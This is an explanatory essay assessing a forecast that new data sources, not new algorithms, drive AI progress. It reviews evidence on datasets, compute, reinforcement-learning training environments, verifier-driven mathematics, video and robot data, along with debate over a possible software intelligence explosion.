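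This is the best evidence in the literature for Morris's weaker thesis, that the field neglects data, but it doesn't test the stronger one. Most of the datasets were selected from the same public crawl of the web, and the improvements between 2019 and 2025 were mainly in scraping and filtering. The newest dataset, for example, uses a classifier to predict which pages will make a model better. In Morris's terms this is curation, not a new source. The Pile, which drew on 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 dataset of pages linked from Reddit. That isn't a fair test of new sources either, because training on patents doesn't help a model answer general-knowledge quizzes in English.

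Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model research was unimportant. They think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. Big training runs fail in ways that small ones don't, and much of the research went into keeping them stable and within memory. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOPs is too small to show that benefit. It may also overstate the value of better data, because small models have little capacity to spare for junk. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

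Beren Millidge, who wrote the 2025 post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had proposed almost exactly this experiment and expected the datasets to matter more. His favorite example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 with practically the same architecture. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. He also points to data-labeling companies with revenues of around $1 billion each, most of it, he believes, from AI labs.

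In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes arrives at a similar split for one case. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and costs $73 with nanochat, a recent open project. He guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

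Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls Millidge's argument the best one he knows for the importance of data, but is only partly convinced. He thinks its strongest point is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. Ho concludes that both data and scale-dependent methods matter, and that data better explains why models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

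Gundlach and colleagues disagree with Millidge less than they seem to. They explain most of the historical gain without data, but they are mostly measuring something else. They measure loss on a fixed body of text, which cleaner or more relevant training data barely improves, while Patel and Han used benchmarks. The largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' account, the switch from LSTMs, was also over before Patel and Han's first recipe.

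Gundlach's team may also have undercounted recent methods. One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the team had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than forty, and listed many from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The commenter put the gain from the Muon optimizer alone at about a factor of 2. The team replied that their study stops in 2023. Even within that period, the study may underestimate the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It assumes a constant factor of 2, while Forethought cites one later estimate of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and another of 20 at 10²⁰, both growing with scale.

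### Could automated researchers speed this up?

If AI systems take over AI research, they might improve the software that makes them, then use the improved version to do more research. Ho discusses whether this loop could keep accelerating without any growth in training compute, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. The usual models depend on a number *r*, defined so that doubling all the research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

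Ho thinks scale-dependent methods make an explosion less likely. If most of the measured progress came from running the transformer with more and more compute, then research effort deserves less of the credit, and a million automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less than the historical trend implies. Forethought's notes add that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. More compute may bring new methods within reach, so automated researchers who started with far larger computers might find many improvements that nobody could detect today.

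Progress that comes from data looks easier to automate. Patel and Han credit the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that past improvements to datasets are the kind an automated researcher could find by filtering the text differently, training a small model and checking whether it improves. Ho allows that an intelligence explosion might come just from building better training environments for reinforcement learning. The worry is that there is only one web, and researchers can refine it only so many times. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can replace it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

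Ho leans against a very fast takeoff, though he puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in software efficiency within a year at about 15%. Patel describes the labs' plan as automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers work out how to learn from much less data. That plan depends on the existence of a method that gets far more out of the same text, so it makes sense only if Morris's third premise is false.

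## The forecasts about verifiers, video and robots

Morris was right that AI companies would race to collect verifiable tasks, but his forecast about what comes next looks weaker so far. The most striking gains since April 2025 have been in mathematics, where models were already learning from verifiers, and those gains came at least partly from more compute and better reinforcement learning. Companies now use video at scale too, but the leading experiments show improvements in video generation, video understanding and robot control rather than in general reasoning.

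In Freethink's reprint, the essay makes four forecasts:

1. Through 2025 and 2026, researchers will compete to "find, categorize, and verify everything that might be verified".
2. The next paradigm shift will come from new or underused data, not from better reinforcement learning or a new kind of network.
3. Google will train on YouTube as soon as that becomes practical.
4. Robots are the other contender, once sensors improve or computers can handle the data.

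Only the forecast about verifiers has a date. Morris hedges the ones about video and robots, saying it's hard to know whether YouTube, robots or something else will be the next big thing.

Forecasts like these are easy to judge too generously, because a company can use a huge new data source without getting much out of it. A source should count as the next paradigm shift only if it also causes a jump in general ability. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the source, then compare the two on tasks that have little to do with it. Web text would pass easily, because a model that learned to predict web pages could also translate and write code.

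### The market for training environments

The first forecast came true, although companies have had to build most of the new material instead of finding it. They build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practice. An environment might be a copy of Excel in which the model has to make a table of revenue by region, which a verifier then scores.

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in January 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups about this market. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. Labs pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

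Total spending is less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments, and forecasts growth of three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would bring spending to $250 million, less than a quarter of the amount The Information reported.

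The market grew during 2026. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reported that nearly half of the new data projects at Scale AI, a large data supplier, involved environments by February. Halluminate has nine employees and sells simulated finance work to four of the top five closed American labs. Its chief executive puts annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures, or around $50 million. Another supplier, micro1, plans to spend $1 billion in twelve months on companies' internal records, such as project histories and operating procedures, and turn them into environments, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026).

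The suppliers think that data is what matters. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, which bought the environment builder Deeptune in July. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, quotes him as saying that models can now learn almost any task that people can define and score, so "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves". Foody has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim is very close to Morris's view. Barber and Denain also call environments a key bottleneck, because compute spent on bad tasks is largely wasted.

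Still, labs spend far more on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend $19 billion on research compute in 2026, and an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of compute, which is more than the price of most tasks. It would be odd to describe what happened as only a data race, though the spending doesn't prove that compute matters more, since web text cost almost nothing.

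Environments also wear out in a way that web pages don't. A common training method has the model try each task several times and then reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. If they all pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare. For a task that the model passes with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include both a pass and a failure is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 2% pass rate, 8 attempts give a useful mixture of passes and failures only 15% of the time, and 64 attempts do so 73% of the time. So a task can be too hard to teach a model anything. It also becomes too easy as the model improves, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding tasks at a pass rate of around 70%. Labs could download the web once, but someone has to keep redesigning verifiable tasks. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that his environments have to double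 in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful.

Training in the environments makes models better at similar work. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Mercor trained Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model, on 1,928 tasks that specialists had prepared. The model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At Barber and Denain's prices, the training tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million.

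It is less clear how well the skills transfer to other tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than other kinds of tasks do. If training on verifiers produced general ability cheaply, labs would have less reason to buy separate copies of Excel, Slack and a Bloomberg terminal. In August 2026 Halluminate tested seven frontier models on 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, and the best averaged 51%. Models left out required changes or relied on instructions that later emails had replaced.

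### From 5% to the Riemann hypothesis

Verifiers have worked best in mathematics. The 5% that Morris cites comes from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where models had to write full proofs. In July 2025, three months after the essay, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

By the summer of 2026 the targets were research problems. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised this bound to 67.2% in August. The company didn't expect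 the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

Just over three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

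Does this count for the essay or against it? Morris can fairly say that it fits his account. He listed verifiers as the newest source, he expected researchers to spend two years getting as much as possible out of them, and the field with the most reliable verifiers has seen spectacular progress. Lean is an especially good verifier because it can check each small result on the way to a long proof. A model can therefore get many verdicts on the way to a theorem, not just one at the end. (Lean can also help without any training, by catching errors while a model works, and it's hard to tell from outside how much of the result is due to each.)

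But this counts against the second forecast. Verifiers were already in his table in April 2025, so AI needed no new source of data to go from failing an olympiad to settling the most famous problem in mathematics. Morris could reply that this was only steady progress within the fourth paradigm. If so, the most important advances can happen without a paradigm shift, and advice about where to find the next shift is much less useful.

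There is also direct evidence that better reinforcement learning helps. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) comparing ways to do it. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*)

- *R*₀ is the success rate before this training and *A* is the ceiling it approaches.
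- *C* is the compute used, and *C*_mid is the amount that delivers half of the possible gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Most design choices changed only how quickly the model approached the ceiling, which fits Morris's argument, but some moved the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same mathematics problems. This is a modest idea, but it improved reinforcement learning, and more training at the lower precision would not have made up the difference.

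Compute also deserves some of the credit. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel) review the labs' plans and conclude that major gains were coming from increasing the compute used in reinforcement learning. *How well does RL scale* reports, based on OpenAI's own charts, that a 10,000-fold increase in that compute raised its models' scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from about 26% to 88%, or roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase.

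The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks this can't go on for long. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he writes that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to improve a model as much as 100 times more thinking at answer time does. Labs could afford the early increases in training compute only because they started from almost none, and he expects later gains to depend mostly on longer reasoning. Progress in mathematics has clearly not stalled since then, but Ord's argument is about cost, and a lab that wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis can pay for a great deal of thinking.

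### YouTube

Morris argues for video first because there is so much of it. People upload about 500 hours to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. He also argues that video contains information missing from text, such as tone of voice, culture and how objects behave.

The third forecast was out of date when he made it. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, from December 2023, already listed video among their training data. In June 2025 Google confirmed to CNBC that it trains both Gemini and its video generator, Veo 3, on a subset of YouTube videos. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had also used YouTube, transcribing more than a million hours of videos to get text for GPT-4.

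Transcripts alone would be a substantial source. If people talked throughout every video at 150 words a minute, a year of uploads would contain about 2.4 trillion words. The real number must be much lower, since plenty of videos are music, games or repeats. Transcripts would also only add more text, not the richer information Morris had in mind.

Three studies give a better idea of what models learn from the pictures. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict a list of numbers summarizing the missing part, instead of every pixel. The model became good at recognizing movements and anticipating what a person would do next. The team then trained it further on less than 62 hours of robot recordings and used it to control robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training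 data. The arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time.

This is an impressive result for 62 hours of robot data, but extra video helped only modestly. Going from 2 million clips to 22 million raised the average score on six video and image tests by 1.0 point, while a larger model added 1.5.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has the title that sounds most favorable to Morris's forecast about video. The researchers gave Veo 3 an image and an instruction, then judged the video it generated. In one test, the image showed a maze and the video had to show a correct path through it. Across 18,384 videos, Veo 3 managed many tasks it had not been specifically trained for, including finding the edges of objects and completing symmetrical patterns. Given ten tries, it solved 78% of small mazes, compared with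 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

Some of this is reasoning by any ordinary definition. The researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the image by itself, which suggests that the language model that rewrites Veo's instructions isn't solving them for it. But a maze on a five-by-five grid is a very easy problem. The study shows that video generators can solve some visual puzzles, but it doesn't show that learning from video makes a model better at law or programming.

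The third study, *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), comes closer to the right test. Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch on mixtures of text, images and video. They found that visual and language data complement each other, and that learning from vision takes far more data than learning from language. So video needn't make a language model worse, but this result is still far from a jump in general ability.

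### Robots and first-person video

Morris expected robots to produce more data than computers could handle. So far, companies have had too little. No source of robot data compares to the internet, so people have to record nearly everything. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots* that the startup microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working.

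First-person video of this kind blurs the line between Morris's two candidates, because it is video that companies collect for robots. These are three of the larger training sets, with the time it takes people to upload as much footage to YouTube:

| Training set | Contents | Hours | Equivalent YouTube uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Internet video | over 1,000,000 | 33 hours |
| GEN-0 (2025) | Robotic manipulation of objects | 270,000 | 9 hours |
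| EgoScale (2026) | First-person video with hand movements labeled | 20,854 | 42 minutes |

Both robot projects found a regular scaling trend. Generalist, the company that built GEN-0, reported that performance improved predictably with more data if the model was big enough. Its 1-billion-parameter models stopped absorbing new data, while its 7-billion-parameter models kept improving. In *EgoScale*, researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere found that prediction error on human hand movements fell by a roughly constant amount each time they doubled the video data. Pretraining on all of it raised a robot hand's average success rate by 54%.

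These trends are the best evidence for the fourth forecast. Language models had similar curves before GPT-3, and investors are hoping for a repeat. But the curves measure only how well a robot handles objects. A robot that can fold any shirt would be very valuable, but it might be no better at anything else.

### Is text the better source?

Morris soon put more emphasis on text. According to a reader's notes on his *Superintelligence From First Principles* (June 2025), he assumes the first superintelligence will be a transformer trained on text, because people have already compressed what they know into text and text tends to follow the course of human thought. His July essay went further by proposing a return to web text.

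There is a good case for this. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or 50 kilobytes of text, while an hour of ordinary online video may take up a gigabyte. If the video is a physics lecture, its transcript contains most of the physics in a file 20,000 times smaller. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that words are clean units which combine into larger meanings. Video has no equivalent, since a pixel is too small to mean anything on its own.

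Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start a company that builds models of the physical world, has long argued the opposite. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he says that current language models won't acquire an intuitive grasp of physics because of how they learn from text. He also says that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model at the time.

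That comparison depends almost entirely on what one counts. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay by the roboticist Eric Jang, cites estimates that people receive a billion bits per second through their senses but consciously perceive only about 10. At 10 bits per second, the same four-year-old has taken in 72 megabytes. The amount a model could usefully learn from must be somewhere between the two figures, and nobody knows where. Jang thinks the internet still holds plenty to learn from that is hard to perceive through text, but that no existing method can compress the full sensory stream in real time.

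LeCun's answer to the problem of predicting pixels, used in V-JEPA 2, is to predict a summary of the video and ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. This seems the most promising way to use video for more than generating video. It is also a new method, so if it works, Morris will have been right about the value of video data but wrong that progress doesn't depend on new ideas.
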